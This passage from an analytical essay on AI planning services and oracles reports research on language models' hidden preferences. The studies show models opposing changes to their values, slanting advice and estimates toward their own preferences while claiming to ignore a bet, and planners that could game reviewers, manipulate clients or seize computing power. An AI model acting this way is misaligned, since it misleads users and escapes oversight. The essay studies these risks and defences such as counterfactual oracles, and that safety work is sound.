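As shown above, a planner can search by outcome without a standing goal. But most planning services now contain a language model, and developers don't write down its scoring rule, so researchers have to find out whether λ in the formula is zero.

The strongest evidence that language models rank world states comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these and asked which implied state of the world each model would prefer. They put each pair in both orders and sampled answers many times, then fitted a model that gives each outcome a bell curve of utilities with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

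P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ turns a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, a language model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Cyclic preferences, such as preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, whereas random choices would produce them in 25%. A fitted utility function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also tended to value intermediate situations according to the outcomes they led to, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted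 utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this finding doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

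These questions came with no request or task attached, so they test for preferences over world states fairly directly, but it is less clear what they measure. A model that always picked the first option would look indifferent here, because the method averages over both orders. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes tests of 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term options. For Anthropic's Claude models, the effect of order was largest when the horizon was 20 to 50 years. A choice that flips when the options change places is weak evidence of a preference. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews earlier research and likewise notes that apparent consistency depends strongly on how researchers ask, and that stated preferences often differ from choices.

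Preferences measured in one setting also predict behaviour in another rather poorly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in games. The researchers looked only at final rounds, where no later moves could explain a difference between predicted and actual choices. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves.

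In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge what a person would value in flights, flats and hotels, rather than what the models themselves preferred. No single utility function reproduced any one model's judgements well. A planner that uses a language model to work out the task goal u_q may therefore have no stable ranking even within one request.

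Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model will work harder for an outcome it prefers. They first repeated the choice experiments on seven models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of choices held back from the fitting. They then gave the models four writing tasks, including grant abstracts and translations, framed as competitions. In the prompt, they promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in the model's ranking. Judges who didn't know which promise a model had received preferred the entries written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

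The models' performance did vary with other changes to the prompt. Entries written with an instruction stressing how much the competition mattered won 76.8% of comparisons against entries written without it. Entries written to fund a plainly harmful cause won 40.5% against entries with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives that operate elsewhere. Their results suggest that λ is close to zero for effort on an ordinary task, apart from the aversion to harm that developers deliberately train into models.

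Advice is different, because there are usually many acceptable answers and the user can't easily check which is best. This matches the case in the X and Y example where the options are nearly tied and a small λ is enough. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' advice about donations followed the models' preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

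Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Value Leakage*. They asked models the same question many times while changing a detail that should have made no difference. In one test, the user has an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer from another company, and asks for research papers on whether interesting work matters, with short summaries. Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when Anthropic was the current employer. Claude Fable 5 cited a well-known paper on making dull jobs more meaningful in 50% of its answers in the first case and 15% in the second, and its summaries of that paper were also more favourable to leaving in the first case. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini showed a slight bias the other way.

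In another test, the user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also described a bet in which an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad cause. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the good side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. A model that ignored the bet would be expected to do so 50% of the time. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet while revising their estimate until it crossed the threshold. This is a preference about something in the world, and it changed the answer given to a user who had asked only for accuracy.

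In the clearest case, the request had no preferred answer. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two weekend activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's choices correlated at 0.82 with the scores it had given the activities elsewhere. When it had a tool that returned the exact time, which it could have used as a source of randomness, it often decided how to read the number after seeing it, and the correlation was still 0.53. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Betley and colleagues couldn't rule out that the scores partly reflect what is good for the friends, in which case the models were trying to help when they had been asked to choose at random.

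These findings don't show that the models match the standing-goal system in the table. The biases were often small, and nobody showed a model shaping an answer to influence later requests. Betley and colleagues say they don't assume a model pursues its values in every context. But the models don't behave like pure per-request planners either, since part of the score seems to come from something other than the request, usually without the user's knowledge.

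A hospital can't detect this bias from a single plan. Betley and colleagues found it only by comparing many answers to nearly identical questions. The head of infection control could do the same on a small scale by swapping the suppliers' names in the price list, running the request twenty times each way, and checking whether the recommendation stays with the same price or the same supplier name.

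## Whether the danger lies in the plan itself

Swapping the suppliers' names can reveal a bias in the hospital's planner, but it can't protect the hospital from an unbiased planner that returns a terrible plan, as in Wei Dai's cancer example. Some researchers think this hazard makes the question of agency irrelevant, because any strong search for plans that would achieve something hard will find dangerous ones, whatever is doing the searching.

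### A list of plans that would work

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a partly fictional account of a conversation by the LessWrong contributor Raemon, presents the alignment researcher John Wentworth's argument that the danger lies in the plan itself. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He argues that even if nobody chooses a plan or carries one out, most plans that might work will involve acquiring resources and setting up some process that pursues the goal and adjusts as it goes, because both help with almost any hard task.

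Most ways of acquiring resources are also bad for people. Wentworth explains this in terms of bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick something out. It takes few bits to describe a process that pursues a goal effectively, but many to describe human values, because they are complicated. So only a tiny fraction of the plans that gain power also respect what people care about.

Most possible plans don't work at all, and Wentworth expects most of the ones that do to be hostile to human values. He thinks many people instead imagine that if they asked an oracle for a hundred plans, about half would be reasonable. Finding the good plan is the hard part, and it stays hard when developers remove the agent and keep only the search.

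Like Dai's example, the argument works even if the planner has no goals of its own.

Yudkowsky had used a stranger illustration in September 2021, in an online discussion published as Ngo and Yudkowsky. He imagined a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind, but if killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them. Whether their deaths would have that effect doesn't depend on anyone's psychology.

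### Plans that nobody has carried out

Ngo asked Yudkowsky about a system that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to select the plans, and why it should matter that its output passes through people before having effects. He gave the example of a system that designs DNA for a laboratory to turn into proteins, and saw no obvious gain in safety from having someone read the sequence and retype it into an email.

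Ngo then described a planner that takes a situation, which may be hypothetical, and returns a plan that would work there. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a coherent thing to build and that it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that training would reliably produce it. He also pointed out that a user could give the planner the real situation without changing the planner's internals, and that one more line of code could then carry out its plans.

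Yudkowsky said that the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find the plan. A program that prints an instruction to Ngo to save the world would be perfectly safe, he said, because finding that plan took no effort. Finding a plan that would succeed requires a detailed understanding of complicated parts of the world, and a search with that understanding is dangerous if its target is slightly wrong. Ngo hoped that training could produce planners that spend 99% of their time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan, perhaps by letting them output only short, general descriptions. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to design molecular machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

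Two months later, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the same proposal by email. In Shah's draft summary, Yudkowsky accepted that stating plans without executing them might be an improvement, though not a big one, because a plan optimised for a goal people hadn't meant could still cause extinction if they followed it without understanding it. Yudkowsky corrected this, saying it was no significant improvement at all if the plans were supposed to be powerful enough, in human hands, to save the world. He said the plans could be too weak to have such large consequences, but then the AI would be about as useful as a rock. He also thought it was confused to say that no agent had wanted the goal, and preferred to discuss the matter without the word "agent".

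Yudkowsky's condition about saving the world matters because he believes that people will have to use an early, very capable AI system for a "pivotal act", a step big enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is a swarm of self-replicating microscopic machines that melts the chips used to run AI. The instructions for building such machines would run to megabytes, and he says that no human could check what they all do. The plan for the hospital's infections is twelve pages long and involves ordinary things such as cleaners, so it is much easier to check.

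Shah replied that a system that only states plans can cause extinction only if the plans are complicated enough that the people executing them don't realise where they lead. He thought there was a real chance that this would be protection enough until AI became capable of a pivotal act. His reply is strong in the hospital case, where ward managers would have to book ambulances for the frailest patients and some of them would ask why. It is much weaker for the DNA sequence, because a technician can carry out every step without learning what the protein does. It is also weaker when many people each see only one step, or when the plan is worded so that a suspicious step seems harmless. The protection depends on people understanding the steps they perform, so Dai's hurried builder loses it by having machines execute the plan.

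### The substitution test

In the comments on Raemon's dialogue, Ngo tested its argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks and leaving everything else the same.

| Version | Task | Ngo's verdict on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A | Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Clearly fails |
| B | Write a Shakespeare-level poem | Very likely fails |
| C | Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably fails |
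| D | Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| E | Cure cancer | Open |
| F | Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| G | Take over the USA | Open |
| H | Solve the alignment problem, that of making AI do what people intend | Open |
| I | Take over the galaxy | Holds, for the sake of argument |

Ngo conceded that developers who look for an oracle able to plan the conquest of the galaxy will very likely end up with a dangerous agent. But the argument has the same structure in every version, and it plainly fails for chess. Something about curing cancer must therefore make the difference, and the dialogue doesn't identify it. Ngo wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do each task would have to be. He wasn't asking whether a highly agentic system would do harm if given one of these tasks, since it might do harm given almost any task.

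One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and founding a company is hard and involves the world at every step. Another commenter thought this made sense but asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

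Others looked at what the planner is allowed to consider. A chess program considers only chess moves, and anyone can check that its output is legal. Without those limits, even a chess planner becomes dangerous. A commenter imagined an oracle that knows about more than chess and looks for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. It advises the player to ask him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about his affair, and he loses on purpose. The oracle has the same task as Deep Blue, but it can consider plans that involve people. A language model differs from the delivery planner in the same way.

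A further suggestion was to ask whether it is easier for the system to solve the problem directly, with known safe methods and the resources it has, or to gain power first. This seems the most useful way to make the distinction, because it explains why the same words fit some tasks and not others. Hospitals already know many direct ways to reduce infections, so a planner has little reason to look for indirect ones, although it could still propose a harmful shortcut that involves no power, such as moving the frailest patients elsewhere. Nobody knows a direct way to cure all cancers or found a ten-trillion-dollar company, so a planner may have more reason to look for indirect ways of doing those.

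When Ngo asked Yudkowsky what separates chess programs from systems that could colonise the galaxy, Yudkowsky said there was no very simple answer, but that part of it was generality, the ability to learn new domains. He compared the problem to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which is possible in principle, but the first system that training produces will probably drive both. On this view, a planner good enough for version E may already have most of what versions F and G require.

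### What the Riemann hypothesis settles

AI has clearly done at least two of Ngo's tasks. Chess programs have beaten grandmasters for decades. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

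The result doesn't decide between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because both had allowed for it. In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said it would plausibly be much easier to build a non-agentic superhuman theorem-prover than to build other powerful systems safely. He would have made such a prover the research priority if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, but he didn't think one could.

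Part of the result fits Ngo's hopes. He had pointed out that humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped human intelligence more for building civilisations than for mathematics. He hoped AI would have the opposite strengths, and it has solved the hypothesis without taking over the world. But this order also reflects what people have asked AI to do, and one commenter made a similar point about humans.

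The kind of system that succeeded is less encouraging. Ngo had imagined a system that understood mathematics deeply, and perhaps some other sciences, but little else. Yudkowsky had imagined one that memorised shallow patterns of proof by practising against itself. Claude is a general model that also writes code and gives advice about job offers, so its proof is no evidence that people can build a system with this ability but without the general knowledge that other tasks on the list require.

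How people checked the proof matters more for planning services. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can still accept the result because Lean checks every step and rejects false proofs. A plan for curing cancer can't be checked this way, because the check would have to predict what happens when people follow it. A planner's client has to rely on a fallible reviewer, whose value depends heavily on what share of the plans are harmful to begin with.

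### Most plans, counted how?

Wentworth's claim about "most plans" depends on how plans are counted. A simple count means little, because varying details that don't matter, such as the colour of the checklist, turns one plan into thousands. His use of bits suggests giving more weight to plans with short descriptions. A language model weights plans differently. It has learned from human writing, including many sensible hospital reports, so it will propose checklists far more often than seizing control of the health ministry.

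Suppose that 1,000 plans would cut infections by a third, and only 10 of them are safe. A planner that picks among them at random returns a safe one 1% of the time. If its training makes it 200 times as likely to propose each safe plan as each harmful one, the safe share becomes

(10 × 200) / (10 × 200 + 990) ≈ 67%.

The harmful plans still exist, but the planner rarely proposes them. A weight of 200 may be far too low for a task that people have often done well. When nobody has done the task before, the model has no successful examples to imitate, so it has to move further from familiar plans to find one that works. This is one reason to expect Wentworth's argument to apply better to cancer than to infections.

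Searching harder also weakens the protection. Suppose each plan a planner writes has a 1% chance of being harmful, but harmful plans always score higher than safe ones, as moving the frailest patients does. If the planner writes n plans and returns the highest-scoring one, the chance that it is harmful is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one plan, about 10% for ten, 63% for a hundred and almost 100% for a thousand. Wentworth's list of all possible plans in order of success is the extreme case, where the planner's learned habits no longer matter.

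The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a related claim in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that when someone grades whole futures by their consequences and picks the best, very few ways of grading would avoid a catastrophic future. Turner was counting possible objectives, whereas Wentworth counts plans. Turner added that people's own goals aren't well described as maximising an objective. His claim therefore applies to a planner that looks for the best outcome, and much less to one that stops at a good report.

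### Reviewing the plans

Raemon's dialogue raises two doubts about the natural remedy, which is to read the plans and reject the harmful ones. Readers may not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and they may have to read a great many before finding a good one.

Both doubts become clearer with numbers. Take the 1,000 plans again, with 10 safe and 990 harmful, and assume that the reviewer approves every safe plan. If she misses a fraction m of the harmful ones, the safe share of what she approves is

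10 / (10 + 990m).

Suppose a reviewer receives about 1,000 harmful plans and 10 safe ones. If she rejects 95% of the harmful plans and approves all the safe ones, about 50 harmful plans get through, and only about 17% of the approved plans are safe. If she rejects 99.9% of the harmful plans, about one gets through, and about 91% of the approved plans are safe. To reach 99%, she could miss only about one harmful plan in 10,000. At a 99.9% rejection rate, she would approve roughly one plan in ninety, so at twelve pages each she would read more than a thousand pages per approval. If she became so strict that she also rejected half of the safe plans, the safe share would fall from 91% to about 83%.

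These figures assume that the planner proposes all 1,000 plans equally often. If training has made 67% of its proposals safe and a reviewer rejects 95% of the harmful ones, about 98% of the remaining plans are safe. So the same reviewer could be nearly useless for one planner and quite good for another. A hospital that measures only how often its reviewer catches bad plans can't tell which case it is in.

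The share of approved plans that are safe can fall if the search favours plans that pass review. Suppose the planner can write each plan in many versions, can predict the reviewer's decisions well, and submits a version it expects her to approve whenever there is one. If each version of a harmful plan has an independent chance of being approved, the safe share falls quickly as the number of versions grows.

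| Versions of each plan | Reviewer rejects 95% of harmful versions | Reviewer rejects 99.9% of harmful versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 91% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

With 1,000 versions, even the better reviewer does hardly better than picking at random. She will also think the process is going well, because the planner no longer sends her anything she would reject. The assumption of independence makes the table too pessimistic for some plans. If she rejects every plan that moves frail patients out of the hospital, no rewording of that step will get the plan past her, and a thousand versions are no more dangerous than one. The assumption fits better when her verdict depends on presentation, or on whether she happens to notice something on page nine.

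Turner has since argued against making an AI aim for high evaluations of its plans at all. He considers designs in which one component proposes plans and tries to get the highest possible grade from another. Such a proposer looks for plans that fool the grader as well as good plans, because both receive high grades. A wiser grader wouldn't remove this incentive. Even if the grade were whatever Albert Einstein would conclude after thinking about the plan for a while, the proposer would search for the plans that Einstein would most overrate.

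He compares this to a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She could make him care about doing what she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. If he cares about her judgment, he gains whenever he can deceive her, whereas if he cares about working hard, he may still make mistakes but has no reason to look for ways to deceive her.

Turner accepts some kinds of planning. A person who thinks of a few plans, asks which feels best and follows it uses a grade but doesn't search for the plan that would produce the best possible feeling. He also accepts that there is little to exploit when people have listed the acceptable plans beforehand or the planner has only a few possible actions. He was about 95% confident that developers wouldn't manage to train a grader that is secure against a proposer of similar intelligence, and he advised them to give up any scheme that requires judging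 every plan an AI could devise.

If the hospital's planner writes four plans without predicting the reviewer's verdict, and she then chooses one, her judgement is a real check. If the search maximises her predicted approval, the plans have already been selected to win her approval before she sees them, so her approval no longer provides that check. Developers can cause the same problem less directly by training a planner on evaluators' scores.

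Turner's remedy is harder to apply to a planning service. He wants the system to care about the result itself, as the second boy cares about hard work. A planner that cared about infections in that way would have a standing goal, which Drexler designed his services to avoid.

### Acting in order to plan

A planner can also do harm before it returns a plan. Hard planning often needs information and computing power that the request didn't supply, and the planner may have to act in the world to get them.

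Suppose the hospital has to choose between two disinfectants. The better one would prevent ten infections and the worse one four, but the ward records don't show which is better. A planner that chooses blindly can expect to prevent seven. A two-week trial on two wards would identify the better product but cause one extra infection, so a planner that runs the trial first can expect to prevent nine. If trials count as available moves in its search, it will run one. It needs only the task goal of returning a good plan to do this, not a standing goal. But the trial puts patients at risk, and nobody has approved it because there is not yet a plan to approve.

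The same reasoning applies to computing power. More computers let the search examine more plans within the hour, so renting them, or taking over idle ones, improves the answer. Bostrom raised this possibility for very powerful searches, but it follows from almost any request that rewards a better plan and lets the planner influence its own resources. Drexler's limits on time and computing power help only if something outside the search enforces them, because a strong search can work around a limit that is only written in its instructions.

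Planning tasks differ in how much of this they need. In their 2021 discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky compared proving theorems with doing science. Yudkowsky pointed out that a scientist has to think up experiments, which means searching for arrangements of the world whose results would distinguish between hypotheses. He accepted that a system working only on data it had no part in collecting, such as particle collider records, would be more dangerous than a pure mathematician but perhaps less dangerous than an active experimenter. However, he couldn't think of a pivotal act that needed only that ability.

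The hospital's report-writing system is in this middle position, since the head of infection control gave it two years of records and it gathered nothing itself. It would be closer to the experimenter if it emailed questions to ward managers, because the questions could change what they do. Under Karnofsky's rule for tools, it would only recommend a trial in its report, and the hospital would get the same benefit once a person approved the trial. But if a hard problem needed fifty rounds of evidence and each approval took a week, the approvals alone would take almost a year, and the hospital would be tempted to let the system collect its own evidence.

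Restricting the planner can also push the dangerous work into the plan. A commenter on Raemon's dialogue considered an AI asked for a plan to win at chess. If its developers penalize it heavily for time spent thinking, the answer that takes the least thinking is a plan to connect some other agent and let that agent win. If the penalty is very small, it will find a way to win and then add precautions, such as disabling the opponent before the match.

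Nate Soares argued in the same discussion that very hard tasks produce plans of this kind anyway, because a full plan would be too large to write down in advance. If each month of the hospital's plan could turn out in five ways, a complete plan for the year would need about 244 million branches. People avoid this by writing instructions such as "run the trial and decide what to do based on the results", which are short because they rely on someone who can reason.

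Soares therefore expected an oracle to respond to a hard enough request in one of four ways: find no plan, run out of time and memory, return a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold, or ask for observations as they arrive and recommend one step at a time. The first two are useless. In the other two, people have to make sure the reasoner itself is safe, and he thought calling the system an oracle only reassured them. He wasn't sure curing cancer was hard enough for this to apply, since an enormous amount of fast trial and error might do it.

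The hospital's plan already contains a reasoner, since someone has to act on the month-four review. Human plans often depend on human judgement in this way, and it makes them safer. Soares's argument is about tasks where no person would know what to do with the results, so the plan has to include a reasoner as capable as the system that wrote it.

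## Plans as messages that affect their readers

Someone has to read the plan before anyone can act on its month-four review, and reading a plan can change people even if they don't follow it. Some critics therefore object that a planning service acts on the world every time it answers, even without access to email or purchasing accounts.

One commenter in a debate under the online post *Interpreting Yudkowsky on deep vs shallow knowledge* argued that separating planning from execution only makes humans part of the planner's "initial plan executing hardware". He thought that passing plans to people is much like passing them to robots if the planner models people well enough.

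The other imagined a user who asks for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, sees that step one is to manipulate the user, and stops reading. The critic replied that if reading step one is enough to manipulate the user, stopping afterwards is too late, and that if reading it reveals the manipulation, a competent planner would foresee this and write something else.

This reply assumes that the planner judges a plan by what happens once people see it. The defender, like Grace, distinguished this from scoring a plan by what would happen if someone carried it out. Printing the plan may technically be an action, but the system need not consider the effects of printing when it chooses what to print. The critic accepted this for a new planner but expected the difference to fade, because users would correct the planner when they saw manipulative plans, and only plans that users didn't reject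 would survive.

Both sides have a point. Anything people read affects them, and even a bus timetable changes where they wait in the morning. Goal-directedness depends on whether the planner chose its words to produce those effects. The critic's point about correction concerns training by approval, which can make the planner's score depend on the reader's reaction again.

### Results, and results if the client accepts

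Drexler made this distinction precise in section 25 of his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. A system can optimise advice either to produce results, or to produce results given that the client accepts it.

Suppose plan A would be worth 100 to the hospital, but it is disruptive, so there is only a 50% chance that the administrator will adopt it. Plan B would be worth 60, and there is a 95% chance that she will adopt it. If she adopts neither, the hospital gains nothing.

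| Plan | Worth if she adopts it | Chance that she adopts it | Score by results | Score by worth if adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 95% | 57 | 60 |

Scoring by results picks B. That choice is harmless in itself, since a tactful consultant might also recommend the plan that her client will accept. The problem is the wording. If V(p) is the worth of plan p and a(p, m) is the chance that the client adopts it after reading message m, the planner maximises

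a(p, m) × V(p).

Each extra percentage point in the chance of adoption adds one unit to plan A's score, so the planner can make A beat B by finding a message that raises that chance from 50% to 58%. A clearer explanation might do that, but so might leaving out how hard the plan will be on the night staff, and the score would be the same either way. Drexler expects such a system to at least distort its assessments of costs, benefits and risks so that fallible clients adopt the plan it rates highest. He thinks the standard problems of dangerous agents would then return in full.

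If a plan is scored only by its value if adopted, V(p), the message's effect on the reader doesn't change the score. Plan A, worth 100 to a hospital that adopts it, scores 100 whether the chance of adoption is 5% or 95%, so the planner gains nothing by persuading anyone. The drawback is that the planner may recommend a plan that the client will reject. Drexler's menus reduce this problem, because an administrator who turns down A can still choose B.

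### Which clients accept

Drexler's argument depends on the claim that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, is independent of how likely the action is. This holds when the planner works out what would happen if the client adopted the plan. It can fail when developers estimate the plan's value from the records of clients who adopted it.

Suppose many hospitals use the service, and half of them are well staffed. Everyone accepts plan A, but only well-staffed hospitals accept plan B.

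| Plan | Worth when well staffed | Worth when short-staffed | Average among hospitals that accept | Average if every hospital adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 80 | 45 |

Plan A is better for both kinds of hospital, but plan B has the better record because no short-staffed hospital ever tried B. A planner that learns from the records will recommend B to everyone, and a short-staffed hospital that takes the advice will get 10 instead of the 20 it would have got from A.

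This mistake also gives the planner a new reason to manipulate its readers. If the score is the average among hospitals that accept, the planner can raise plan A's score from 60 to 100 by wording the plan to deter short-staffed hospitals, perhaps with a daunting list of training requirements. The score can rise this way even if fewer hospitals accept.

The calculation therefore has to treat adoption as an intervention, as if someone had assigned the plan to the hospital regardless of whether it would have accepted. Statisticians write this with the word "do":

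E[V | B accepted] = 80, but E[V | do(adopt B)] = ½ × 80 + ½ × 10 = 45.

The mix of hospitals changes with the plan in the first average but not in the second. Developers can estimate the second from ordinary records by comparing hospitals only with others that have similar staffing, but only if the records include everything that affects both acceptance and results. Staff morale, for example, is probably missing from them.

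Data on real advice have the same problem. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, those who had followed its advice reported greater gains in well-being than those who hadn't. But the pattern was just as strong in a control group that had discussed hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues warn that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

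Random assignment solves this only in part, since researchers can assign people an offer of advice but can't make them use it. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a large public hospital in China. Randomly chosen patients were offered a chatbot to consult before their appointments, and 17% used it. Users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, so comparing them directly with non-users would have been misleading.

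Chen and colleagues compared everyone who was offered the chatbot with patients of the same doctors who weren't. The offer cut the share of patients who left with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. If the offer affected only the 17% who used the chatbot, its effect on them was 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 points. That estimate applies to patients who use a chatbot when offered one. We can infer little from it about the other 83%, just as we can infer little about reluctant hospitals from a planning service's results with willing ones.

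### Readers who change without adopting

Even a correct calculation leaves out the plan's effects on a reader who rejects it. Suppose the infection plan blames careless night nurses, and the administrator turns it down but trusts the nurses less afterward. A score based on the plan's worth if adopted doesn't count this harm, so the planner has no incentive to cause it or to avoid it.

The chatbot in the Chinese hospital had a similar side effect. It attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects developers' fear of legal liability. The slant affected patients' appointments, where the share of visits that included tests rose 2.7 points from 23%. Patients also reported less satisfaction and less intention to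 follow their doctors' advice, although the surveys were small and some of these estimates are imprecise. Nothing suggests that the chatbot chose its words to change prescriptions. Removing the reader's reaction from the score therefore removes a motive for influencing her, but the output can still influence her.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, some of them about assigned personal topics. About 43% of those personal conversations became emotional support. The researchers asked participants before and after the trial whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and found that the support shifted these preferences even among people who hadn't chosen it. A user who gets a daily plan from a planning service could likewise come to rely on it without deciding to.

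### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Plans depend on forecasts, which people also read. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable. For example, a trusted oracle that forecasts rising share prices may make them rise.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example from intensive care in which more accurate forecasts are worse for patients. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. The table shows the average squared error of three possible forecasts (a lower error is better).

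| Forecast | Extra care? | Actual risk of death | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |

No forecast of these patients' risk of death can be right, because a forecast above 70% triggers care that lowers the risk, and a forecast of 70% or less is too low. The forecaster does best by predicting exactly 70%, which doesn't trigger the care, so nine in ten of these patients die.

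The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Accurate forecasts would be 20% and 90%. The doctors would then give the extra care, and the forecaster's average squared error would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But if it forecast a risk above 90% with extra care, the doctors would withhold that care, and its accurate 90% forecast without extra care would have an average squared error of only 0.09. The false forecast would improve its score and would go untested, because no one would give the extra care.

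Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that this problem is general. With a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a decision maker who always takes the option that looks best will get the best option. This limits what Drexler's condition can achieve. A planner that maximises a plan's worth if adopted has no reason to steer the client, but it relies on a forecaster to estimate that worth, and a forecaster scored on accuracy may have a reason to steer.

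Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A lie that moves the doctors towards a more predictable option then helps the other forecasters just as much, so the liar gains nothing. Hudson proved that this arrangement lets the decision maker find the best option, assuming the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a simple simulated environment, training models this way also removed manipulation they had learned earlier.

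### Armstrong's counterfactual oracle

Armstrong, who had pointed out that planners will favour plans that bring the user back, proposed scoring a system only on answers that nobody reads. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls such a system a counterfactual oracle. Someone asks it for a number, such as next month's infections, and it produces an answer. With some small probability, an "erasure" then hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the true number and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward, and the operators shut it down before reading the answer.

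The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the value to expect if nobody reads it. A manipulative message earns nothing. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the same reasoning as a diagram of causes, in which the state of the actual world has no influence on the oracle's reward.

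Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on the forecasts. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The oracle's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could have been exactly right by predicting 10.5, because publishing that forecast would have raised the company's profit to 10.5.

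If an oracle's answer becomes wrong once people read it, that is a drawback for someone who wants to know what will happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that it is an advantage for someone who wants a warning, because a good warning leads people to prevent what it predicts. A forecast of an outbreak on the surgical ward, for example, is useful if it leads the hospital to prevent the outbreak.

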